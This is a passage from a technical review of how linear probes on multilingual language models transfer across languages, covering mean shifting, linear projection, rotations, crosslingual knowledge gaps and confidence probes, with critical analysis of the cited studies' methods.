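It sends (−2, 1) to (1, 2) and the other three states to their English counterparts. Centring is necessary because a matrix always maps (0, 0) to (0, 0) and so can't remove an offset by itself. Without centring, the least-squares matrix gives scores of 1.00, 0.14, 0.29 and −0.57, and the first unanswerable question is still misclassified.

Xiao and colleagues report exact figures for mean shifting between English, Thai and Chinese on the premise questions. They computed the averages first from about 480 training questions in translation, and then separately from about 7,000 untranslated questions per language from SeaRefuse.

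| Transfer accuracy | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.10% | 66.25% | 85.25% | 86.03% |
| Averages from translated questions | 75.57% | 78.90% | 86.53% | 86.48% |
| Averages from untranslated questions | 71.98% | 77.85% | 86.00% | 86.56% |

Mean shifting raises accuracy at layer 4 by 22 points, but only to the likely baseline of 75% for calling every premise true. It stopped the probes from failing systematically at that layer, but it's not clear that it recovered any shared signal. At layers 17 and 18, accuracy is about 11 points above that baseline with or without the correction. For these three languages, the boundaries in the later layers are already nearly parallel and close to the right place, and an offset explains little of the remaining mismatch.

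This comparison leaves out Khmer and Lao, although an offset might matter more for them. Across all the languages, mean shifting raised transfer accuracy substantially, but it remained below same-language accuracy. Since a new threshold can't rotate a decision boundary, Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in orientation and to stretching along some dimensions.

Untranslated questions work about as well, which is useful because translations into low-resource languages are expensive. The two samples still need a similar mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the Lao sample in the offset example had contained only unanswerable questions, its average would have been (3, 3). The shift would then have given answerable questions a score of 2 and unanswerable ones a score of 0, which is exactly at the threshold. Some hallucination detectors normalise hidden states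 separately for each language, so they also need a similar mix in each language.

### Language as a direction

Mean shifting works best if the hidden states of two languages differ by about the same vector for every text. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) studied such differences as "language vectors", which they computed as the average hidden state of texts in a target language minus the average for the same texts in English. This is the mean-shifting correction with its sign reversed, except that they averaged over all tokens instead of using only the last one.

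They computed vectors for 19 languages from a single set of translated sentences, at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hindi and Urdu had the most similar vectors, followed by Catalan and Galician. Hindi and Urdu are very close as spoken languages but use different scripts, so the vectors reflect more than script. Other groupings are harder to explain. Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese were grouped together, although they belong to four different families.

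Kirtane and Huang also tested whether the vectors affect a model's answers. They gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language, and added that language's vector to the hidden states, usually those of the English examples. On school maths problems in 12 languages, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.0% to 65.9%. Accuracy was 63.6% with the vector of the most similar other language and 62.1% with that of the least similar. Random vectors of the same length gave 62.4%, so part of the gain did not depend on language information. The order of the other results is consistent with each vector carrying information about its own language. However, the experiment tested maths problems and doesn't show that the vectors preserve a knowledge-boundary signal.

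In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied when languages behave as separate linear directions. They used the vectors with which a model scores each possible next token. For a contrast such as English to French, they averaged the differences between these vectors across pairs of translated words. They computed all 28 contrasts among eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

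To compare two directions γ and γ′, they used the product

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′

where Σ is the covariance of the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. Dividing by Σ reduces the weight of directions along which all tokens vary a lot, so that two unrelated concepts should have a product near zero.

For most contrasts, word pairs left out of the average still differed along the estimated direction, while random word pairs did not. The effect was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Directions for contrasts with no language in common were nearly at right angles. Marinov and colleagues note that this can happen by chance in a space with so many dimensions, so they put more weight on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. The four Germanic languages formed a rough tetrahedron, with closer relatives nearer together. Adding a direction to the model's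 state changed the probabilities of the expected words but gave little control over the text the model generated.

This supports a roughly fixed offset between languages, at least for individual words. But all eight languages are Germanic or Romance and use the Latin alphabet, and the analysis covers the model's input and output representations rather than its middle layers. It therefore provides little evidence about whether English and Khmer differ by a fixed vector at layer 19.

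A fixed offset between two languages' hidden states also doesn't guarantee that the label has the same direction in both. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) offers some evidence from grammar. Rahbar trained probes on the hidden states of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, to separate sentences with correct subject–verb agreement from sentences with an error in 17 languages. In 223 of 272 language pairs, adding one language's probe direction to the model's states while it processed the other language increased its preference for the correct sentence more than adding a random direction did. The languages therefore share part of a grammar direction that the model uses.

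Rahbar's probes transferred less well between languages whose syntax differed more (r = −0.66). But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages, performed at chance or below even on their own language. Without these four, the correlation weakened to −0.47, though excluding them also narrowed the range of distances. Poor transfer to or from a distant language may simply mean that the probe or the model works badly in that language, as may be the case for Khmer.

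### Linear projection

Xiao and colleagues' other correction is linear projection, which multiplies each target state by a matrix. Write the hidden states of n training questions as the rows of two matrices, X_s for the source language and X_t for the target language, so that row i in both is the same question. Least squares looks for the W that minimises

‖X_s − X_t W‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between all the numbers in the source states and in the projected target states. Setting the derivative to zero gives

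X_tᵀX_t W = X_tᵀX_s

If there were more questions than dimensions, we could usually solve this by inverting X_tᵀX_t. Here n is about 480 and a state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so the inverse doesn't exist and infinitely many matrices satisfy the equation. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written X_t⁺, selects the solution whose squared entries have the smallest sum:

W = X_t⁺X_s

To compute the pseudoinverse X_t⁺, one factors X_t into UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition) and forms VΣ⁺Uᵀ, where Σ⁺ replaces every non-zero singular value σ by 1/σ. The paper's formula doesn't centre the states first. This may matter little with so many dimensions, because W can use any component shared by all the states in place of a constant term.

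In Qwen2.5-7B, linear projection nearly closes the gap between transfer accuracy and same-language accuracy. Xiao and colleagues say that the matrix "robustly captures geometric relationships rather than overfitting to example-specific features". The probes succeeded on new questions, so the matrix had not merely memorised the training pairs. But the fit on the training questions is no evidence of shared geometry. The matrix W has about 12.8 million entries. If the 480 target states are linearly independent, it reproduces all 480 source states exactly, and it would do so even if each Thai question were paired with a random English one.

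Success on new questions has a simpler explanation, which Xiao and colleagues don't discuss but which follows from their formula. With x as a row and w as a column, the source probe gives a projected target state the following score, before adding b:

xWw = xX_t⁺(X_s w)

The vector X_s w contains the source probe's scores for the source-language versions of the n training questions. Multiplying it by X_t⁺ gives the least-squares weights for predicting those scores from the target-language states. The "projected" probe is therefore an ordinary linear regression in the target language, trained on the translated questions to predict the source probe's scores for the originals.

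If the probe and the matrix are trained on the same questions, those scores are almost a copy of the labels. The probe normally fits its training questions almost perfectly, so it gives nearly every true-premise question a positive score and nearly every false-premise question a negative one. The regression is then effectively trained on the English labels, transferred to Thai through the translations, and its accuracy should be close to that of a probe trained directly on labelled Thai questions. Such accuracy requires only the weakest of the three claims, that Thai has a linear boundary of its own. The method would work equally well if the Thai states came from a different model.

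The paper's description implies, but doesn't state, that the probe and the matrix are fitted on the same questions. It uses the same symbol for the source-language training set in both corrections, fits both on the "training" examples, and reports about 480 pairs per run, which matches the number of questions used to train a probe. Using separate questions would weaken the objection but not remove it, because the source probe's scores on new questions would still be good guesses at their labels, and the regression would learn from those guesses.

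Near-complete recovery by linear projection is therefore weaker evidence of shared geometry than the more modest results from the other methods. Zero-shot transfer uses no target-language data in the probe, and in mean shifting such data affects only the threshold.

Two further experiments would show how much the matrix relies on shared geometry:

- Shuffle the pairs within each label before fitting W, so that each Thai question with a true premise is matched with a random English question that also has a true premise, and likewise for false premises. This destroys the translations but keeps the labels. If accuracy barely falls, the method was only passing labels across.
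- Fit W on ordinary translated sentences, such as news text, and then test the English premise probe on projected Thai questions. These sentences carry no premise labels that W could pass on, so high accuracy would be evidence that the geometry itself carries over.

The second experiment could also score questions along random directions. If W maps Thai states onto English ones, a projected Thai question should have the same score along a random direction w as its English version. A matrix that has learned only to carry over the labels would fail this test.

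Controls of this kind can overturn a conclusion. In another experiment, Rahbar trained language models to make their internal geometry resemble recordings of brain activity from people reading the same sentences. Similarity to the recordings rose from 0.10 to 0.34. When he shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the sentences, similarity still reached 0.31.

### Why Khmer probes do better on other languages

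The previous results left it unclear whether low-resource languages really transfer better than high-resource ones, but linear projection seemed to show that they do. When Xiao and colleagues projected other languages onto Khmer, the Khmer probe was more accurate on those languages than on Khmer. They found the same for Lao and call this "weak-to-strong generalization".

Their explanation is that projection removes noise. In their view, English states contain many details that are irrelevant to the task, such as syntax, while limited training text forces the model to represent Khmer more compactly. Projecting English onto Khmer would then remove those details and keep the information relevant to the task.

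They support this with two measures of how many dimensions a set of states occupies. The effective dimensionality is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The participation ratio is (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where the σ are the singular values of the centred states. It equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is lower if a few of those directions account for most of the variance.

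| States | Effective dimensionality, original | After projection | Participation ratio, original | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, projected onto Khmer | 116 | 87 | 26.26 | 19.29 |
| Khmer, projected onto English | 103 | 97 | 15.93 | 18.07 |

The algebra suggests a simpler explanation that requires no special property of Khmer. English is now the target language and Khmer the source, so the projected probe is a regression on English states, trained on the Khmer probe's scores. If those scores nearly match the labels, the projected probe is nearly the same as an English probe. English probes are more accurate on English than Khmer probes are on Khmer, so the result would then show that English states separate the premises more cleanly.

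The dimensionality figures also fit this account. A projected English state is xX_t⁺ times the matrix of Khmer training states, which makes it a weighted sum of Khmer states. English would therefore take on some of Khmer's compactness whether or not the discarded variance was noise. On new questions, a regression also recovers only part of the variation, which tends to lower the dimensionality in both directions. Khmer's fell from 103 to 97 when it was projected onto English, although English occupies 116 dimensions. The participation ratio moved towards that of the destination language in both cases.

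Denoising could still be part of the explanation. If so, English states projected onto Khmer should be easier to classify than the original English states are for an English probe, but the main comparison for the Khmer probe is between projected English and unprojected Khmer.

Xiao and colleagues report that projection sometimes beats a language's own probe. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer, 88.15%, came from a Malay probe at layer 29, and the best for Thai, 88.31%, came from a Chinese probe at layer 30. These are the highest results among many combinations of layer and source language, so some of the advantage may be luck. The source probe's scores may also be better training targets than plain labels, because they indicate how clear-cut each question is.

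### Rotations

A more restricted map has less freedom to pass labels across. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, replaced the arbitrary matrix with a rotation. Their method, RoSh, subtracts the target-language average from a state, rotates the result and adds the English average:

x → (x − μ_t)R + μ_s, where RᵀR = I

The condition on R makes the map preserve every distance between states, so it can't stretch some dimensions or discard others. If A and B hold the centred target and English states, and the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is R = UVᵀ. The calculation needs translated claims but no labels.

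Ahmad and colleagues tested eight models on 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. They fitted the rotations on half of the claims and tested them on the other half. They put each corrected state back into the model, at up to three layers, and measured whether "true" or "false" was then the model's more likely answer. They did not train a probe to read the corrected states, and they used labels only to choose the layers.

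The clearest case is Arabic in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The AUROC of the model's own verdicts was 0.523, close to chance, although a linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.871. The correction raised the verdicts' AUROC to 0.841. The hidden states already contained the information, but the later layers did not use it as they did in English. Averaged over all models, the method closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages.

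The shift alone produced 43% of the full gain and the rotation alone 74%. A shift can't improve a linear probe's AUROC, but here the shifted states pass through further non-linear layers. These figures suggest that truth boundaries in different languages are rotated relative to each other as well as offset. That would also explain why mean shifting left a gap in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. Every model did better with the correct pairs than with scrambled ones.

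An unconstrained map fitted on the same pairs did worse than no correction. Linear projection can still work for a probe, which reads only one direction, but the model's later layers use much more of the state, and the same matrix can damage the rest of it. The design of Ahmad and colleagues doesn't completely rule out label passing, since a rotation fitted on translated claims could carry some of the model's English verdicts into Arabic, although it has less room to do so because it must preserve every distance. None of the eight languages has as little training text as Lao, and true or false claims differ from questions a model can't answer.

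Even a successful rotation doesn't show that a model handles two languages in one shared space. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned a single language, from separate texts and with separate vocabularies. Their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when two models arrange the same sentences in the same way. Across 36 language pairs, last-layer similarity averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. For English and the low-resource language Amharic, the middle-layer figures were 0.81 and 0.41, so similarity was high, but more of it remained when the sentences were shuffled.

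Zhou and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to map one model's hidden states onto another's. More flexible maps reproduced the states more closely but were worse at finding the matching sentence. When they inserted rotated English states into the German model during a test on capital cities, the German model's answer usually changed to the English model's.

A rotation can thus align the geometries of two models that never shared parameters, perhaps because texts in different languages describe much the same world. A good map from Thai to English within Qwen could arise for the same reason. It would show that the two sets of states have a similar shape, but they might still lie in different parts of the model's space. Uncorrected zero-shot transfer is better evidence for a common space, because there is no reason to expect the boundaries of separately trained models to point in the same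 direction.

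## Facts a model can recall in one language but not in another

A model may answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, even when it represents the two languages in similar ways. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, a question drawn from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. The model gave the right year, 1992, with high confidence in Hindi, but often gave a wrong year in Hebrew. The fact is therefore inside the model's knowledge boundary in Hindi, but outside it or near its edge in Hebrew.

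Researchers explain such gaps in three ways. In the storage account, the model stores the fact in a form tied to Hindi, so a Hebrew question can't retrieve it. In the access account, the model stores one copy for all languages, but the Hebrew question doesn't retrieve it, perhaps because of how Hebrew spells the name. Both accounts describe a "knowledge barrier". In the variance account, the Hebrew question does retrieve the fact, and the correct year is still the most likely answer. But the model gives other years more probability than it does in Hindi, so its answers vary more from sample to sample.

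### Evidence for a knowledge barrier

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic*, a test based on facts that probably appear in only one language in a model's training data. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. Gemini wrote a question from each article, and annotators checked the questions and their translations. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages, for a total of 4,608.

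The overall score is the share of facts that a model gets right both in the language tested and in the article's own language. The transfer score is the same share, counted only among facts that the model gets right in the article's language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. The small open model Olmo 2 7B scored 1.6% overall and 17.2% on transfer. Transfer was much better between languages that share a script. Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but transfer between it and other languages in the Latin alphabet was as good as it was for the European languages.

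Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its overall score was 34.5% without a hint, 41.4% with the name of the article's language and 47.4% with the article's title as well. When the prompt contained the relevant text in its original language, the score was 94.3%. They conclude that the model can work across languages but has difficulty retrieving facts across them. The gain of about seven points from naming the language suggests that the model had stored some of these facts but didn't recall them without a hint, since a language's name can hardly reveal the answer. The title may sometimes reveal it, as "Tobias Meister" would for a question about Brad Pitt's German voice.

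The transfer score does not account for random variation between attempts. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on 80% of attempts, whatever the language. The model then has no gap between languages, but its transfer score is only 80%. A second attempt in the article's own language would give a fairer baseline than 100%.

The test also assumes that a fact missing from one language's Wikipedia is rare in that language's training text. Researchers who train their own models can control which facts that text contains. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English-to-Persian experiment that removes facts from the Persian training text. One baseline model with no Persian training still chose the right answer in Persian 26.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of the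 language.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, introduced the term "crosslingual knowledge barrier". They translated each question and its options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into a random mixture of five European languages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.82% to 68.61%. Part of this fall has little to do with recall, because the models tended to avoid options that weren't in English. When Chua and colleagues translated only one wrong option, accuracy was higher than on the all-English test.

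Fine-tuning experiments give researchers more control over where a model's knowledge comes from. One set of experiments trained models in English on facts about 200 invented authors, which could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data in any language. The models then answered better in English than in French, German, Spanish or Italian. However, the scoring measured word overlap with the English answer, so a correct reply in French could lose points.

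Another of their results suggests that the models have trouble accessing facts rather than storing them. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text in mixed languages improved the models' scores on a Harry Potter quiz in several languages. A keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells in that text, so the fine-tuning probably helped the models understand the questions or use facts they already had, rather than teaching them the answers.

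Knowledge editing tests more directly how facts are stored. Researchers change some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question in one language, then ask the question in others. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) uses this method to study whether languages share stored facts. If they share a single copy, the new answer should appear in all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, English edits carried over to German but much less well to distant languages, according to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026). This suggests that stored facts are tied to a language. But *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) reports that the same fact generally activates a shared set of neurons in different languages. Even if languages share a copy, an edit may fail to carry over because questions in another language reach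 that copy through weights the edit didn't change.

### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Piratla and colleagues argue that most of the gap involves no barrier. They start from the standard decomposition of mean squared error:

MSE = bias² + variance

For a question about a year, bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the correct year is 1992 and a model answers 1962, 1992 and 2022 equally often, the bias is zero and the mean squared error of 600 is all variance. If the model always answers 1950, the variance is zero and the mean squared error of 42² = 1,764 comes entirely from bias. Averaging many answers would remove the error in the first case but not in the second.

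Most answers aren't numbers, so Piratla and colleagues model the scores z that a model gives to each possible answer, after merging translations of the same answer. In the language of the original article, the scores follow a normal distribution:

z ~ N(μ_s, σ_s²I)

The model converts these scores into probabilities and samples an answer. In another language, the scores come from a mixture:

z ~ κ·N(μ_s/τ, ησ_s²I) + (1 − κ)·N(μ_b, σ_b²I), with τ ≥ 1 and η ≥ 1

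The part with μ_s/τ represents the variance account. Dividing by τ brings the scores closer together and η adds noise, but the same answer still has the highest average score. For example, if two answers score 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95%, which drops to 73% when τ = 3. The part with μ_b represents a barrier, where a different answer has the highest average score. The weight κ runs from 0 (all barrier) to 1 (all variance), and its average over all questions is π.

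Taking a majority vote over many samples should raise agreement between languages under one account and lower it under the other. Suppose the model answers 1992 in Hindi, while in Hebrew 1992 has a probability of 30% and seven other years have 10% each. The Hebrew vote will nearly always pick 1992 and match the Hindi answer. If a single wrong year has a probability of 50% instead, the vote will nearly always pick that year, and agreement will fall below the 30% expected from single answers. Piratla and colleagues prove bounds that move in these two directions as variance falls.

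They tested this with ten answers per question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, on ECLeKTic and the mixed-language version of MMLU. Combining more answers narrowed the gap between languages on both tests. They estimate that variance explains the gap for about 90% of questions in ECLeKTic and 95% in MMLU.

These estimates are weaker than they look. For ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues turned each answer into a vector and measured the distance between the average vectors for the original language and the others. Their π is the share of questions for which this distance fell between one answer and ten. But if m_s and m_t are the true averages, and v_s and v_t the variances, the expected squared distance after n answers is

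‖m_s − m_t‖² + (v_s + v_t)/n

This falls as n grows even when the bias ‖m_s − m_t‖ is large, so a barrier could also produce a high π. For MMLU, the appendix defines mismatch as the difference between the probabilities of the option the model rates most likely in each version. If the model gives A 90% in English and B 90% in the mixed version, the mismatch is zero although the answers differ.

The ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, about 18% of the total, provide better evidence because Piratla and colleagues could compare accuracy directly. After they combined ten answers, the difference in accuracy between the original language and the others was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But there were fewer than 100 original questions, so the test could have missed a gap of several points. Answers that centre on the right year are also weak evidence of recall by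 themselves, since a model with no training data about Kreeda Bharti could still guess that it was founded in the later twentieth century.

### How much of the gap closes

Piratla and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing variance within a single prompt. In TrEn-5, the prompt contains the question and five translations of it, none in the script of the original article, and the model has to give one answer that fits them all. In TTA-1, the prompt instructs the model to translate the question into a random language before answering. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic in the original article's language, then in the other languages, with the gap in brackets.

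| Model | No intervention | TrEn-5 | TTA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 / 40.5 (10.6) | 52.4 / 44.7 (7.7) | 56.8 / 47.1 (9.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 / 46.5 (12.2) | 57.1 / 50.9 (6.2) | 66.1 / 57.5 (8.6) |
| GPT-5 | 53.0 / 45.2 (7.8) | 52.4 / 47.8 (4.6) | 66.2 / 55.0 (11.2) |
| DeepSeek | 38.7 / 27.1 (11.6) | 36.3 / 30.0 (6.3) | 45.6 / 27.0 (18.6) |

TrEn-5 closed between 27% and 49% of the gap. Lower accuracy in the original language accounts for 19% of this narrowing for GPT-5, 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45% for DeepSeek. According to the abstract, a simple instruction "improved target accuracy by 20-25%", which matches the relative gains from TTA-1 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But TTA-1 raised GPT-5's accuracy even more in the original language, so its gap grew from 7.8 to 11.2 points. Most standard deviations for original-language accuracy are between 4 and 6 points,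 so the change in any one model's gap is uncertain.

Names seem to cause much of the gap between languages. When Piratla and colleagues kept the question translated but restored its names to their original form, the gap shrank by 60–70% for Gemini 2.0 models. This is consistent with models storing the fact but failing to retrieve it, although a name in Hindi script might also activate knowledge tied to Hindi. Rare spellings don't always block recall. Models correctly answered a question about the Indian site Pavagadh in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

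Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared extra sampling with a change of language. On ECLeKTic questions asked in a language other than the source article's, direct answers were right 38.4% of the time. Reasoning in the language of the question raised this to 44.6%, and combining 13 attempts in that language raised it to 50.6%. A single attempt reached 53.1% when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. The variance account predicts the gain from extra samples, but it doesn't explain why one attempt in a well-chosen language did at least as well as 13 in the language of the question.

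The access and variance accounts are compatible. If a Hebrew name activates the stored fact only weakly, the correct year may still be the most likely answer, but by a smaller margin, so the model's answers will vary more. Piratla and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which the language-specific part of a hidden state adds noise to the answer. They expect their analysis to hold only for languages with enough training text, so it may not apply to Khmer or Lao.

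Models sometimes give different but valid answers in different languages. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) sampled answers repeatedly and found that models' mix of answers varied by language. The differences were largest for facts that can have several valid answers, such as a person's occupation, and smallest for capitals. Asking Gemma 3 12B in English to take the perspective of a German or Bulgarian person moved its answers towards those it gave in that person's language. The model could therefore give those answers in English, and Manev calls the inconsistency "at least partly a selection problem".

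### What a probe should report

Whether probing can reveal these gaps depends on the choice of label. The table shows ten hypothetical answers in each of three languages to the question about Kreeda Bharti.

| Language | Ten answers | Shared label | Likely label from one answer | Label from the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1992 ten times | Answerable | Known | Known |
| Hebrew | 1992 three times, seven other years once each | Answerable | Unknown | Known |
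| Japanese | 1975 nine times, 1992 once | Answerable | Unknown | Unknown |

The shared label is the same in every row, like the premise labels of Xiao and colleagues, so it does not show that the model usually fails in Hebrew and Japanese.

If the storage or access account is right, a probe for wrong answers should give a high score in Hindi and a low one in Japanese. The correct scores are the same under both accounts, so the probe can't be used to distinguish between them. If the variance account is right, a yes-or-no output loses information, and the probe should instead estimate the share of correct answers, which is 0.3 in Hebrew. Kadavath and colleagues trained their English P(IK) output on this kind of target. A separate probe could predict whether the most common answer is correct, which would show where sampling again is likely to help.

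Linear projection could also hide a language-specific boundary, because it gives translated questions the source probe's scores. The Japanese question about Kreeda Bharti would get the Hindi score, "known", although the model nearly always answers 1975 in Japanese.

Labels based on a model's own answers in each language would show which facts it can recall in one language but not in another, provided that each label draws on repeated answers and counts every valid answer as correct. A useful starting point is *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions from 91 languages, in the original and in English translation, and sorted the results into four groups: correct in both, only in the original, only in English, or in neither.

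A model can know facts that it fails to recall in English. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% in the original languages and 71.3% in English, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.7% in the original languages and 47.0% in English. Some of GPT-5.5's deficit in English may come from meaning lost in the machine translations. Because each question was answered only once per language, some questions also fall into the "only" groups, meaning they were answered correctly in just one language, by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of being right in each language, and the attempts are independent, it will be right in just one language on half of the questions on average, even though its knowledge boundary is the same in both.

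The best test for a probe would use questions that a model reliably answers correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. For each question, we would check whether the probe gives a higher score to the version that the model answers correctly. General difficulty can't explain success, because both versions ask for the same fact. But a probe comparing Hindi and Hebrew, for example, could succeed by always scoring Hindi higher, so the test also needs facts that the model knows only in Hebrew. ECLeKTic could supply both kinds, since it includes 64 questions from Hindi articles and 29 from Hebrew ones.

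## Predicting confidence and difficulty in languages the probe never saw

Premise labels are the same in every language, so they can't show that a model knows a fact in French but not in Japanese. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) instead labelled each question by whether the model answered it correctly in the language of the question. They trained a probe to predict this label in one language and tested it in five others.

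### Right and wrong answers in six languages

Kyriakou and colleagues drew questions from two datasets with parallel translations. They took 5,237 short factual questions from MKQA, leaving out those whose answers change over time. From Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, they kept 4,215 questions that make sense without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered the questions in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. Accuracy ranged from 12% (Qwen3 on MKQA in Japanese) to 40% (Qwen3 on Global-MMLU in English).

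GPT-4.1, or a smaller version of it, compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong. To check these labels, two native speakers of each language judged 50 answers. When the two speakers agreed, the model's verdict matched theirs 90.3% of the time. The model did worst in Japanese, where it rejected 5 of the 13 answers that both speakers had accepted. Each label also depends on a single sampled answer, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

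The probe reads all layers at once:

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ

p = σ(v·h̄ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The layer weights α_ℓ are positive and sum to 1. Training sets them together with v and b, so the probe can give more weight to the layers that help most. One version of the probe reads the last token of the question, before the model answers, and another reads the last token of the answer.

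The main experiments trained the probe on French. Spanish is a closely related test language, while English is less closely related but dominates the models' training data. The table gives the AUROC of the probe version that reads the answer. The last column compares it with a probe trained on the test language, averaged over the four settings.

| Test language | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, Global-MMLU | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU | Average loss against own probe |
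|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training language) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | – |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.040 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.043 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.045 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.085 |

Transfer works in most of these settings. Performance drops least for Spanish, as we would expect from its closeness to French. Script seems to matter little by itself, since performance drops about as much for Russian, which uses Cyrillic, as for Polish, which uses the Latin alphabet. English gets no advantage from being the dominant training language.

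The figures for the question's last token are the right ones to compare with premise probes, because the model has not yet written anything at that point. They are lower, averaging 0.71 on French and 0.68 on the other five languages. A model's state before it answers therefore carries some information about whether the answer will be right, and some of that information transfers to other languages, but a detector built on it would make many mistakes.

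The clearest failure is Qwen3 on the Japanese MKQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.64. A probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 with the same labels, so the judge's mistakes can't explain the gap. A probe trained on English scored 0.78, so training on another language can still work for Japanese. In Llama, the French probe did well on these questions (0.77) and the English probe did badly (0.64). Linguistic distance can't explain that reversal, because neither French nor English is related to Japanese. Without the Qwen3 result on MKQA, the average loss for Japanese falls to about 0.04, the same as for English.

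Kyriakou and colleagues also built a mass-mean probe from the French answers, using Marks and Tegmark's method on a middle layer. It reached 0.83 on the Japanese questions where the trained probe failed, but only 0.67 on French. The Japanese result may therefore be partly luck, but it suggests that a usable direction existed and that the probe trained on French had learned a different one.

### Ranking answers and putting a number on them

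The trained probe ranks answers no better than sequence likelihood, a much simpler method. Sequence likelihood scores an answer by the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, adjusted for length, and needs no labels in any language. Across the five unseen languages and four settings, its AUROC averages 0.77, against 0.75 for the probe, and is higher in 12 of the 20 comparisons. Another method, P(True), uses the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true, and often ranks answers at or below chance.

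The probe's advantage is in calibration. Its calibration error averages 26% over those 20 cases, compared with 48% for sequence likelihood. Verbalised confidence, where the model outputs a number from 0 to 100, has errors between 47% and 72%. An error of 26% is still large, and part of it may come from how Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe.

Most answers were wrong, so they gave each correct answer extra weight in training, equal to the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Call this ratio r. A probe that fits the weighted data perfectly overstates the odds of a correct answer by the same factor:

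q/(1 − q) = r · p/(1 − p)

where p is the true chance that the answer is right and q is the probe's output. Qwen3 got 18% of the French MKQA questions right, so r is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would then receive a confidence of 66%. Dividing the odds by r would undo this without any new labels.

Kyriakou and colleagues find that calibration transfers best between languages in which the model is about equally accurate. A probe trained on a language where the model is often right will overestimate the model's accuracy in languages where it is right less often. This explains several cases of poor calibration, but not the most surprising one. On MKQA, Llama was right 27% of the time in French and 24% in Spanish, but the French probe's calibration error in Spanish was 54%, even though its AUROC there was a respectable 0.77.

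A fixed offset between the two languages would produce that combination. The researchers used French averages to standardise the hidden states in both languages, which would leave such an offset in place. Mean shifting would remove it using only unlabelled Spanish questions. Temperature scaling, one of the remedies that Kyriakou and colleagues suggest, would not remove the offset, because dividing all scores by the same number does not move the zero point.

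### Which layers the probe relies on

For the answer's last token, training gave less weight to the early layers and more to the middle ones. This pattern was similar whichever language the training data was in. For the question's last token, the weights were more even across layers.

Kyriakou and colleagues tested whether the weights matter by disabling three neighbouring layers at a time, either setting their weights to zero or swapping their contributions between questions. Disabling middle layers made the probe worse, but disabling later ones sometimes improved its performance on unseen languages, perhaps because those layers contain details specific to French.

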